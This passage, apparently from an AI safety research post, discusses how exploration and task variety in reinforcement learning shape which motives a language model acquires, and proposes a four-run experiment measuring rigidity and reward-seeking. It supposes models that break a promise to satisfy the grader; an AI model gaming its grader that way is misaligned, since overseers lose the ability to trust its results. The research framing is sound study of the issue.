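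Varied attempts and varied tasks probably work better together. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which motives get evaluated at all. A very rare motive may never appear in a run, however many environments the developer includes. The toy model's smooth equations leave this out, because in them even the rarest disposition grows a little at every step. More varied attempts would make a rare strategy more likely to turn up, and more varied tasks would give it more places to earn reward. The same should hold for a good disposition, such as checking whether the user still wants the result.

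An experiment on both rigidity and reward-seeking would need four runs from the same starting model with equal compute, one for each combination of few or many environments and ordinary or more varied sampling. Researchers could measure rigidity by changing the task partway through, as Liu and colleagues did, and reward-seeking by instilling opposite beliefs. If the worry about variety is right, models trained on many environments would be the quickest to drop an outdated action and the most likely to break a promise to satisfy the grader.
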